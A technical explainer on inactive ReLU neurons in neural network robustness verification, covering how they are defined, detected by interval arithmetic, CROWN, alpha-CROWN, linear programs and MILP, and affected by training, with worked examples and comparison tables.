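# Inactive ReLU neurons in neural network verification: how they arise, how they are removed, and what removal does to the bounds

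## What does a robustness verifier compute, and what is an inactive neuron?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets some requirement on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs cannot prove this. The requirement researchers study most is robustness. For example, a classifier that labels a handwritten digit as a 7 should still label it as a 7 after a small change to every pixel. Ordinary training does not ensure this, and for many networks some tiny changes flip the label. A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within a stated range flips the label.

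Most verifiers work on networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes in a number z and outputs y = max(0, z), so it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Over a small region of inputs, many ReLUs output zero for every input. They contribute nothing to the network there, but they can still degrade the verifier's calculation.

### The smallest margin

Take a classifier f that computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. Take one input, and suppose the classifier gives it the label A. The input box of radius ρ contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most ρ. For a rival label B, the margin is the difference

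m(x) = f_A(x) − f_B(x),

which stays positive as long as A beats B. If the smallest value of m over the box is positive, no input in the box can turn A into B, and if this holds for every rival, the network is robust on the box. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, state the problem in this form, as do Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*. Proving robustness is therefore a minimisation problem, with one minimum to bound for each rival.

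The network itself is a chain of simple steps. Write h_0 for the input x and h_k for the outputs of the k-th hidden layer. Then

h_k = max(0, W_k h_{k−1} + b_k) for k = 1, …, L, and f(x) = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1},

where training has set the weights W and the biases b, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. The number that enters a ReLU, one entry of W_k h_{k−1} + b_k, is that neuron's pre-activation z. The scores are linear in the last hidden layer, so the margin is too. Everything awkward about the problem comes from the max.

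This example uses a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of three neurons. The original input is (1, 1) and ρ = 1, so each coordinate ranges from 0 to 2.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Range over the box | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ = x₁ − 3 | −3 to −1 | inactive |
| 2 | z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 | 1 to 5 | active |
| 3 | z₃ = x₁ − x₂ | −2 to 2 | unstable |

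Let the score of A be y₂ and the score of B be 2y₁ + y₃ + 0.5. At (1, 1) the scores are 3 and 0.5. At every point in the box, the margin is A's score minus B's, m = y₂ − 2y₁ − y₃ − 0.5.

### Inactive, active, unstable

A neuron is inactive if its pre-activation is at most zero for every input in the box. Neuron 1 is inactive because it turns on only when x₁ is above 3, and x₁ is at most 2 in the box. Its output y₁ is therefore 0 throughout the box, and its weight of 2 in B's score has no effect. A neuron is active if its pre-activation is at least zero for every input in the box. Neuron 2 is active, so y₂ = z₂ throughout the box, and one could replace its ReLU with the identity function. Neuron 3 is off at (0, 2) and on at (2, 0), so no bound on z₃ can prove it inactive or active.

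The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a ReLU "inactive" if it outputs zero at one particular input, regardless of its output elsewhere in the box. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses "stably inactive" for a ReLU that outputs zero over the whole region. A more troublesome difference is that this paper and the more recent *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) define all three states by computed limits l ≤ z ≤ u: a neuron is inactive if u ≤ 0, active if l is positive (or at least zero, depending on the paper), and unstable otherwise. These definitions are convenient for a programmer, but computed limits can be wider than the true range, so a neuron that is off over the entire box may have a positive u. It is safer to treat "inactive"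 and "active" as facts about the network and the box, and "unstable" as a description of the computed limits. A neuron that is inactive in fact but unstable by its computed limits is a missed inactive neuron.

### Why nobody simply computes the minimum

If we fixed each ReLU as either on or off, the network would be linear, and finding the smallest margin would be a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But as Katz and colleagues observed, n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. They tested their verifier on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

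Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, but their proof had flaws. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired it for the complementary question of whether some allowed input leads to a given kind of output, and showed that this is hard even with a single layer and a single output. They also showed that the problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLUs is capped, so the difficulty lies in the on/off choices. In the worst case, verification is hard even in a small input box. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it remains hard for every input set that contains an open set, however tiny. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment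 and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that brute-force enumeration is close to the best possible in how its running time depends on the input dimension.

Once a verifier has proved a neuron active or inactive, it no longer has to enumerate that neuron's states, and in real networks it can do this for most neurons. Tjeng and colleagues counted proven and unstable neurons in digit classifiers, using a radius of 0.1 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, they could prove, on average, about 3,130 inactive and 1,553 active, which left 121 unstable. A second network with the same architecture but a different training method had 875 proven inactive, 3,383 proven active and 546 unstable. Mean verification time was 3.5 seconds for the first network and 136 seconds for the second. Network size cannot explain the difference, since both networks have the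 same number of ReLUs. The unstable neurons probably do not explain all of it either, because the verifier could also rule out more rival labels at the start in the first network.

### Relaxations and the triangle

A relaxation swaps the exact problem for an easier one. It allows every combination of neuron values that the network can produce, and some that the network cannot. Minimising over a larger set can only give a lower number or the same one, so

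relaxed minimum ≤ true minimum.

If the relaxed minimum is positive, the true minimum is also positive and the proof is done. If it is zero or negative, the box may contain an input for which B equals or exceeds A, or the relaxed minimum may occur at a combination of values that no input produces. We can't tell which from the relaxed minimum alone, so the question stays open.

The standard linear relaxation of a ReLU comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It needs layer bounds, the computed limits l and u on each pre-activation, which Ehlers first obtains by interval arithmetic (pushing the range of each input through the network, layer by layer). For a neuron with l < 0 < u, the relaxation replaces y = max(0, z) by three inequalities:

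y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and y, these cut out a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU between l and u runs along the two lower sides. Salman and colleagues point out that this triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, though relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be tighter for a whole network. Many fast verifiers use a slightly looser relaxation, which keeps the upper side of the triangle and replaces the two lower sides with a single lower bound y ≥ αz, with α anywhere between 0 and 1, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes. With one line above and one below, the verifier can carry linear formulas from layer to layer without calling a linear-programming solver, a method called bound propagation.

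In the small network only neuron 3 needs a triangle. Its limits are l = −2 and u = 2, so y₃ ≤ (z₃ + 2)/2. The margin falls as y₃ rises, so the relaxed minimum takes y₃ at this upper side:

m = (x₁ + x₂ + 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 − 0.5 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 0.5.

The smallest value over the box is −0.5, at (0, 0). The pre-activation z₃ is 0 there, so the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows 1. The real margin at that point is +0.5, which is also its minimum over the box, so the network is robust but the relaxation fails to prove it.

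This is common in practice. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that incomplete methods could only certify radii less than half the true one. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this layer-by-layer kind, but the smallest label-flipping change an attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change they could rule out.

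Neurons 1 and 2 cause no such loss. As u falls to 0, the upper side of the triangle drops to the horizontal axis, and together with y ≥ 0 it forces y = 0. Below 0 the formula itself no longer makes sense. For neuron 1, with l = −3 and u = −1, it would demand y ≤ −0.5 at z = −2, which contradicts y ≥ 0. So once a verifier has proved u ≤ 0, it must drop the formula and set y = 0 outright. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, has exactly this rule: the upper and lower bounds are both the zero line, and the neuron adds no gap. (Ueda and colleagues state their limits for the value after the ReLU, so in their notation a proven inactive neuron has u = 0.)

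### From "unknown" to an answer

An incomplete verifier stops at the relaxation and either proves robustness or returns "unknown". A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds a proof or a counterexample, which is an actual input in the box that changes the label. If it runs out of time, it gives no answer either. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool in the field's annual contest earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

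Branch and bound is the usual way to make an incomplete method complete. The verifier computes a relaxed minimum, and if the result is not positive, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It can cut the input box in two, or it can pick an unstable neuron and treat "off" (z ≤ 0, y = 0) and "on" (z ≥ 0, y = z) as separate cases. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) explains that the neuron's triangle disappears because both cases are linear. Splitting neuron 3 in the small network gives a margin of x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 in the off case and 2x₂ + 0.5 in the on case. Neither falls below 0.5, so the split proves that the margin is positive, which the single relaxation could not do. The search discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. It ends when no case remains or when it finds an input where the real network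 has a negative margin. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verification methods were special cases of this scheme. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, combines it with bound propagation on graphics processors. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, up to 2^U for U unstable neurons.

Loose layer bounds inflate U. Improving them during the search also takes a lot of computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing implementations compute them once at the start and do not update them. This would do no harm in the small network, because neuron 1 takes its input directly from the box and interval arithmetic gives its exact range. Deeper in a network, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other ReLUs, and the computed range can be much wider than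 the true one.

The weights and the box alone determine whether a neuron is inactive, but a verifier can prove it inactive only if the layer bounds are tight enough. An inactive neuron that the verifier has not proved inactive may lower the bound in a triangle relaxation. It may also make a semidefinite relaxation, which tracks products of neuron values as well, hard to solve at all. Ueda and colleagues delete every neuron that their layer bounds prove inactive before solving. They stress that this cannot find all inactive neurons, because doing so would take almost as much computation as solving the original problem.

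## When does a neuron stay off over a whole box of inputs?

A short formula is enough to determine exactly whether a neuron in the first hidden layer is inactive over the box. In deeper layers, the same formula gives only an upper bound on the neuron's pre-activation.

### The exact test in the first layer

A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b computes z = w·x + b directly from the input. Write an input in the box as x = x̄ + δ, where x̄ is the centre and every entry of δ lies between −ρ and ρ. Then

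z = w·x̄ + b + Σ w_i δ_i.

The coordinates of the box move independently, so all the terms of the sum can reach their maxima at once. The largest value of w_i δ_i is ρ|w_i|, which occurs at δ_i = ρ if the weight is positive and at δ_i = −ρ if it is negative. With ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the weights, this gives

largest z over the box = w·x̄ + b + ρ‖w‖₁.

The neuron is inactive exactly when this number is at most zero. If it is positive, the neuron turns on at the corner of the box that attains it, so the test identifies every inactive neuron. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the neuron is active exactly when w·x̄ + b − ρ‖w‖₁ ≥ 0.

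Take w = (0.6, −0.8), b = −0.5 and x̄ = (0, 0). The pre-activation at the centre is −0.5 and ‖w‖₁ is 1.4, so the neuron is inactive over the whole box when −0.5 + 1.4ρ ≤ 0, or ρ ≤ 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.357. At ρ = 0.3 the largest pre-activation is −0.08. At ρ = 0.4 it is 0.06, and the neuron turns on at the corner (0.4, −0.4).

### Why more inputs make a neuron harder to keep off

The term ρ‖w‖₁ is the neuron's swing, the most that moving within the box can add to the pre-activation at the centre. In the example, the line where z = 0 is at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the origin, so the neuron would stay off over a disc of radius 0.5. The box reaches the line at a smaller ρ because its corners are farther than ρ from the centre, and that distance grows with the dimension.

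Suppose a neuron has n weights, each equal to 1/√n or −1/√n. The weight vector has Euclidean length 1 for every n, but ‖w‖₁ = n · (1/√n) = √n. At ρ = 0.1, the swing is 0.14 for two inputs, 2.8 for the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit image, and about 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image. If the pre-activation is −1 at the centre of the box, the neuron stays off over the whole box when it has two inputs, but it can turn on for either image size.

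Common initialisation schemes scale weights roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that in an untrained network, the expected interval width grows from one layer to the next by a factor of n/2 times the average absolute weight. The ½ appears because a ReLU halves the width on average. Under the widely used Xavier initialisation, the measured factor was 1.30 for neurons with 27 inputs, 6.00 for 576 inputs and 45.25 for 32,768. Neurons in a convolutional layer take input from only a small patch of the layer below, so n is often modest, but it can be very large in a fully connected layer. At the start of training almost every neuron is unstable, and most become inactive or active as training proceeds.

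### Why the test stops being exact after the first layer

A second-layer neuron takes its inputs from ReLUs, and each of those has its own range over the box. Putting these ranges into the formula gives

u = w·c + b + Σ |w_i| r_i,

where c_i is the midpoint of the i-th input's range and r_i is half its width. This is interval arithmetic again. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is certainly inactive. The converse fails, because the inputs to this neuron all depend on the same x and may be unable to reach their worst values together.

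*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single input x between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons have pre-activations x + 2 and 2 − x, which are always positive, and the next neuron adds their outputs. The sum is 4 for every x, but interval arithmetic adds the ranges 2 to 3 and 1 to 2 and returns 3 to 5. If the adding neuron has a bias of −4.5, its true pre-activation is always −0.5, so it is inactive. Interval arithmetic fails to detect this because its computed range is −1.5 to 0.5. Reaching the upper limit would require x = 1 in one hidden neuron and x = 0 in the other.

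A better method can handle this particular case, but there is almost certainly no fast, exact test for all cases. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, proved that deciding whether a neuron is stable (always inactive or always active) over a given set of inputs is NP-hard. They attach one more ReLU to a network's output, which turns a question about the output's sign into a question about that ReLU. For example, if the ReLU's input is the score of B minus the score of A, it is inactive exactly when B never beats A in the box. A fast, exact test for inactive neurons would therefore also be a fast, exact robustness verifier. Sälzer and Lange's hardness result covers networks with only one hidden layer, so the problem is already hard for neurons in the second layer.

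### Smaller boxes

Shrinking the box around a fixed centre can only add inactive neurons. Every input in the smaller box is also in the larger one, so a neuron's largest pre-activation cannot go up. The same is true of active neurons, and both results hold in every layer. The number of neurons that interval arithmetic proves inactive cannot fall either, because narrower input ranges give ranges that are no wider at any later step.

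If a neuron's pre-activation is strictly negative at the centre, the neuron is inactive over every box up to some positive radius. In the first layer that radius is |w·x̄ + b| / ‖w‖₁. It is 2 for neuron 1 of the small network in the introduction, where z₁ = x₁ − 3 and the centre is (1, 1). For neuron 3, z₃ = x₁ − x₂ is zero at the centre, so every box around (1, 1), however small, contains inputs that turn the neuron on and inputs that turn it off.

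Branch and bound benefits from splitting the input box in two, because every neuron that is inactive over the whole box stays inactive over each half, and others may become inactive too. A neuron that is inactive over a box around one image may still be active for some inputs in a box around a different image.

### Off at one input, off over a box, off on all data

A neuron can output zero at one input, over a whole box of inputs, or on every example in a dataset. People usually call it dead in the last case.

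The neuron with w = (0.6, −0.8) and b = −0.5 shows how a dead neuron differs from an inactive one. Suppose the dataset is (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). The pre-activations are −0.5, −0.32 and −0.74, so the neuron is dead on this data. But it is not inactive over the box of radius 0.4 around (0, 0), because it turns on at (0.4, −0.4), which is not in the dataset. If we add (1, 0) to the dataset, the neuron is no longer dead, because its pre-activation there is 0.1, but it remains inactive over the box of radius 0.3 around (0, 0).

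A single input in the box that turns the neuron on is therefore enough to disprove inactivity, but data cannot prove it. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) use this in their search for neurons that are stable over all valid inputs. They first run the training set through the network and note which neurons are on for some inputs and off for others. Those neurons cannot be stable, so the slow exact search can skip them. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, this step alone made the search faster by a median factor of 3.2.

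Some methods remove neurons based on data. Xiao and colleagues replaced a ReLU with zero if it was active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity if it was inactive on fewer than 10%. On a digit classifier, this cut the average solving time from 11.71 to 6.43 seconds and lowered test accuracy only from 98.99% to 98.94%. A robustness proof for the pruned network is valid for that network, but it does not guarantee that the original network is robust.

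Shi and colleagues call a neuron "inactive (dead)" when its computed upper bound is at most zero over the box around one image. A neuron that is "dead" in this sense may well turn on for the next image.

### How training changes the count

Training sets the weights and biases, so it also determines how many neurons end up inactive. In Tjeng and colleagues' two classifiers for digits, about 65% of neurons were proven inactive in one and about 18% in the other. The studies below date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards, so their percentages may not carry over to networks trained today. Some report how many neurons are inactive, while others report only how many are unstable, so the split of the rest between inactive and active is unknown.

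**L1 regularisation** adds a multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the training loss. This shrinks ‖w‖₁ and therefore the swing. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) trained 31 digit classifiers with two hidden layers for each setting. They then used exact integer programming to find the neurons that are off for every possible image with pixels from 0 to 1. These images form an input box centred at mid-grey with ρ = 0.5. For a first-layer neuron, the test on this box reduces to whether the bias plus the sum of the positive weights is at most zero.

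This condition is demanding, and no neuron in any of their networks met it without the L1 penalty. With a mild penalty, networks with 100 neurons per layer had on average 29.7 inactive neurons out of 200, and accuracy rose slightly, from 98.00% to 98.14%. A penalty five times as large raised the count to 61.6 and lowered accuracy to 97.14%. The researchers observed that the penalty made a neuron's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias, which is consistent with the formula. The penalty also made some neurons stably active, so under the larger penalty 77.5% of all neurons were stable but only 30.8% were inactive.

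Xiao and colleagues found that L1 regularisation also made verification far easier. On an adversarially trained digit classifier (one trained on inputs altered by an attack), their verifier proved robustness for 19% of the images tested, with a limit of one hour per image. When they added the L1 penalty, the proportion rose to 82% with a limit of two minutes per image, and test accuracy fell from 99.17% to 99.00%. They attribute this to sparser weights, which leave fewer variables in the linear programs, so the speed-up is not evidence about inactive neurons in particular.

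**A loss that favours stable neurons** acts directly on the layer bounds. Xiao and colleagues computed the bounds l and u for every neuron during training and added the term −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss. The term is near +1 if l and u have opposite signs and are not too close to zero, and near −1 if they have the same sign. For example, it is 0.995 for bounds of −2 and 2, and −0.999 for bounds of −3 and −1. Bounds of 1 and 3 also give −0.999, so the term does not favour inactive neurons over active ones.

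At a high setting, this loss left a digit classifier with 16% as many unstable neurons as the same network trained without it. Verification became 65 times faster, and test accuracy dropped by one percentage point. Gentler settings made verification 4 to 13 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 8/255, the share of test images that the verifier could prove robust in two minutes rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. These results include the number of unstable neurons but not how many neurons became inactive.

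**Certified training** minimises a computed bound on the worst loss over the box. The version that needs the least computation gets the bound from interval arithmetic, and Shi and colleagues explain why this favours inactive neurons. An inactive neuron passes on an interval of width zero, an unstable one an interval of width u, and an active one the full width u − l. Turning neurons off is therefore an easy way to lower the bound, regardless of how it affects the classifier.

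They measured the effect on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Their remedy includes batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the pre-activations in each layer. The table compares the network with and without batch normalisation, apparently with the rest of their method unchanged. It also includes the 100-neuron-wide digit classifiers from the L1 experiments.

| Network and box | Inactive | Active | Neither | Accuracy on unaltered images |
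|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all images, no L1 penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Digits, all images, mild penalty | 14.9% | 14.5% | 70.6% | 98.1% |
| Digits, all images, five times the penalty | 30.8% | 46.7% | 22.5% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255, interval training, no batch normalisation | 90.6% | 7.4% | 2.1% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255, interval training, batch normalisation | 75.9% | 21.3% | 2.8% | 48.3% |

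The digit rows and the CIFAR-10 rows use very different boxes, so comparisons are mainly useful within each group. The CIFAR-10 shares also rest on computed bounds, so the true shares of inactive and active neurons could be somewhat higher. With batch normalisation, fewer neurons were inactive and the network did better on both measures, with the share of test images it could not provably classify correctly falling from 69.9% to 65.6%. Inactive neurons may not explain the whole difference, because batch normalisation also helps ordinary training, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the imbalance was milder when a linear relaxation was used early in training, since that relaxation is exact for active neurons too.

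**Linearity grafting** replaces the ReLU in some unstable neurons with a straight line az + c. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started from an adversarially trained network and chose neurons that were unstable on many images and mattered little to the output. They tuned a and c along with the weights. A grafted neuron is linear for every input, so it is no longer unstable, but it is inactive only if a and c are both zero.

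Grafting half the neurons of a seven-layer digit classifier reduced the share of unstable neurons from 31.3% to 5.9%. The share of images that the verifier proved robust at radius 0.1 rose from 0.1% to 82.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points. With the same architecture on CIFAR-10, the share proved robust at radius 2/255 rose from 1.3% to 39.1%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 62.2%.

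On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues also chose neurons in the same way but forced them to output zero. This gave 48.4% proven robust and 73.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 50.4% and 74.1% with tuned lines and 37.4% and 80.0% with no change. Most of the gain in provability and most of the loss in accuracy came from removing the bend in the ReLU. Whether the neurons then output zero or a sloping line changed each figure by only one or two percentage points.

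## How are inactive neurons found, and why are some missed?

To prove that a neuron is inactive, a verifier computes an upper bound u on the neuron's pre-activation and checks whether u is at most zero. The bounding methods in this section are all sound, meaning that u is never below the true maximum. They therefore never label a neuron inactive when some input in the box activates it, but they can miss a neuron that is inactive.

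The cheapest method takes little more time than running the network once. The most expensive can take hours on a few hundred neurons. A small example shows what the extra time buys. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1, and four ReLUs in the first layer compute

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₃ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂), y₄ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

A neuron in the second layer adds these outputs and subtracts 3, so z = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ − 3.

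The true range of z is easy to find by hand. The pre-activations of neurons 1 and 4 are negatives of each other, so at most one of the two outputs is positive and y₁ + y₄ = |x₁ + x₂|. Likewise, y₂ + y₃ = |x₁ − x₂|. These two absolute values add up to twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which ranges from 0 to 2 in the box. So z runs from −3 to −1, and the neuron is inactive.

### Interval arithmetic

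Each first-layer pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so each output ranges from 0 to 2. Interval arithmetic adds the four upper bounds and gets u = 8 − 3 = 5. Reaching 5 would require all four outputs to equal 2 at the same input, which is impossible because y₁ and y₄ can never both be positive.

The method needs about two matrix-vector products per layer, one for the midpoints of the ranges and one for their half-widths. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes it as simple and fast but very weak, especially in deep networks.

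### CROWN

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, carries linear formulas through the network instead of ranges. To find an upper limit on z, it starts from the formula for z in terms of the previous layer's outputs and works backwards:

1. It replaces each ReLU output that has a positive weight with the upper side of its triangle, and each output that has a negative weight with a lower line y ≥ αz. The result is a linear formula in that layer's pre-activations.
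2. It substitutes the weights and biases, which gives a linear formula in the outputs of the layer below.
3. It repeats these steps until only the inputs remain, and then computes the formula's largest value over the box exactly, as for a first-layer neuron.

This procedure leaves active neurons unchanged, so terms can cancel. In Xiao and colleagues' example, the x terms cancel in z = (x + 2) + (2 − x) − 4.5, so CROWN gives an upper limit of −0.5, which is exact. Interval arithmetic gave 0.5.

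The four-ReLU neuron is harder because all four of its inputs are unstable. Each has l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side of its triangle is 1 plus half the pre-activation. The four pre-activations sum to zero, so the outputs sum to at most 4 and z ≤ 4 − 3 = 1. This bound is much lower than 5 but still positive. At (0, 0) all four actual outputs are 0, but each triangle allows an output of 1.

CROWN takes time of order m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons, because it needs bounds for every neuron and each layer needs its own backward pass. Zhang and colleagues used it to bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly uses the same relaxation and gives the same bounds, according to *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. More running time does not improve these bounds, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) points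 out.

CROWN sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the upper and lower lines the same slope. On two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. But the slope that minimises the area does not always give the smallest u.

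### α-CROWN

A neuron with a single input shows why the slope matters. Let x range from −1 to 2, and let two hidden neurons compute p = max(0, x + 1) and q = max(0, x). The next neuron has z = p/2 − q − 0.7. Since p is active, p = x + 1 and z = x/2 − q − 0.2. The output q has a negative weight, so CROWN replaces it with its lower line αx:

z ≤ (1/2 − α)x − 0.2.

CROWN's rule sets α = 1 because 2 is larger than 1, which gives a limit of 0.3, at x = −1. Setting α = 0 gives 0.8, at x = 2. Setting α = 1/2 cancels the x term and gives −0.2, which is the true maximum. This maximum is negative, so the neuron is inactive, but CROWN misses it because its choice of slope gives a positive limit.

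α-CROWN searches for better slopes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, observed that any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so one can adjust the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient descent to make the bound as tight as possible. (The formula printed in the paper minimises the lower bound over α and maximises the upper bound. It should do the opposite.) Gradient descent may not find the best slopes, but the bound is valid whenever it stops. On graphics processors, this can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

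The slopes also affect the layer bounds l and u of neurons in later layers. These bounds determine the upper side of each neuron's triangle, so α-CROWN can tighten the triangles in the middle of the network while it tightens the final bound.

α-CROWN doesn't help with the four-ReLU neuron. All the neuron's weights are positive, so its upper limit uses only the upper sides of the triangles and contains no α to optimize, and the first-layer bounds are already exact. α-CROWN therefore gives an upper limit of 1, the same as CROWN. Ueda and colleagues use α-CROWN to find the neurons they delete, so their preprocessing would leave this one in the semidefinite program.

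### One linear program per neuron

A verifier can use a linear-programming solver to find the largest z allowed by all the triangles below a neuron, instead of substituting one line at a time. It has to work layer by layer because each triangle needs the limits l and u from a previous step. A network with N neurons needs up to 2N linear programs, and the programs grow with depth. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on small networks, solving them for every neuron was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

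Tjeng and colleagues reduced computation time by running interval arithmetic first and solving linear programs only for neurons that were still unstable. On one digit classifier, this cut the mean time for computing layer bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image. The final verification problem was just as tight, because lowering u has no further effect once a neuron is proved inactive.

A linear program can prove more neurons inactive than CROWN, but not necessarily more than α-CROWN. Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes α correspond to the linear program's dual variables, so with the same layer bounds, the best slopes give the linear program's optimum. α-CROWN can do better than a linear program with fixed layer bounds because it improves those bounds as it runs. On an example network from Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN soon gave tighter bounds than a linear program built on unoptimised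 layer bounds, and a new linear program built on the improved bounds was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

This method also misses the four-ReLU neuron. The point with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and all four outputs equal to 1 satisfies every triangle's constraints, so the linear program also returns z = 1. The bound is loose because each ReLU is relaxed separately, so a more accurate solver would not tighten it.

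Relaxing neurons jointly can remove the loss. Everywhere in the box, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and y₃ + y₄ ≤ 1 − x₁. Adding these gives y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ ≤ 2, so z ≤ −1, which is exact. The choice of pairs matters. Pairing y₁ with y₄ doesn't help, because the best upper bound on y₁ + y₄ is 2, which the separate triangles already imply. *Beta-CROWN* lists kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA as verifiers that relax several neurons jointly and can give tighter bounds than the best single-neuron relaxation.

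Splitting the input box also tightens the bound. In the quarter where x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0, neuron 1 is active, neuron 4 is inactive, and the pre-activations of neurons 2 and 3 range only from −1 to 1. CROWN then gives z ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 2, which is at most 0. The other three quarters are the same by symmetry, so four runs of CROWN prove that the neuron is inactive over the whole box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of such pieces at once on a graphics processor. But halving the range of every input gives 2ⁿ pieces for n inputs, which is far too many for an image with 784 pixels.

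If a verifier splits the inputs into cases, a proof that a neuron is stable has to cover every case. Zhong and colleagues exclude β-CROWN, the component of α,β-CROWN that handles cases where a neuron is fixed on or off, from their list of methods for detecting stable neurons. A bound proved for only one of those cases may not hold for inputs outside it, and the neuron may be off in that case only because it was fixed off.

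### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, allows some variables to take only whole-number values, which is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y = 0 if a = 0 and y = z if a = 1. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle again. To test whether a neuron is inactive, the solver maximises its pre-activation subject to these constraints for all the neurons below it. If the solver runs to completion, it returns the true maximum, apart from rounding errors.

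The solver starts from the triangle relaxation and splits on the values of a. For the four-ReLU neuron, the first upper bound is 1, and it stays at 1 whether neuron 1 is fixed on or off. Fixing neuron 2 as well gives four cases, each with an upper bound of 0, which is enough to prove the four-ReLU neuron inactive. Fixing the remaining neurons lowers the bound to the true maximum of −1.

The table lists the upper limit each method gives for the three examples. All three neurons are inactive, so a positive number means the method misses that neuron.

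| Pre-activation z | Interval | CROWN | α-CROWN | Linear program | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 2) + (2 − x) − 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| p/2 − q − 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ − 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

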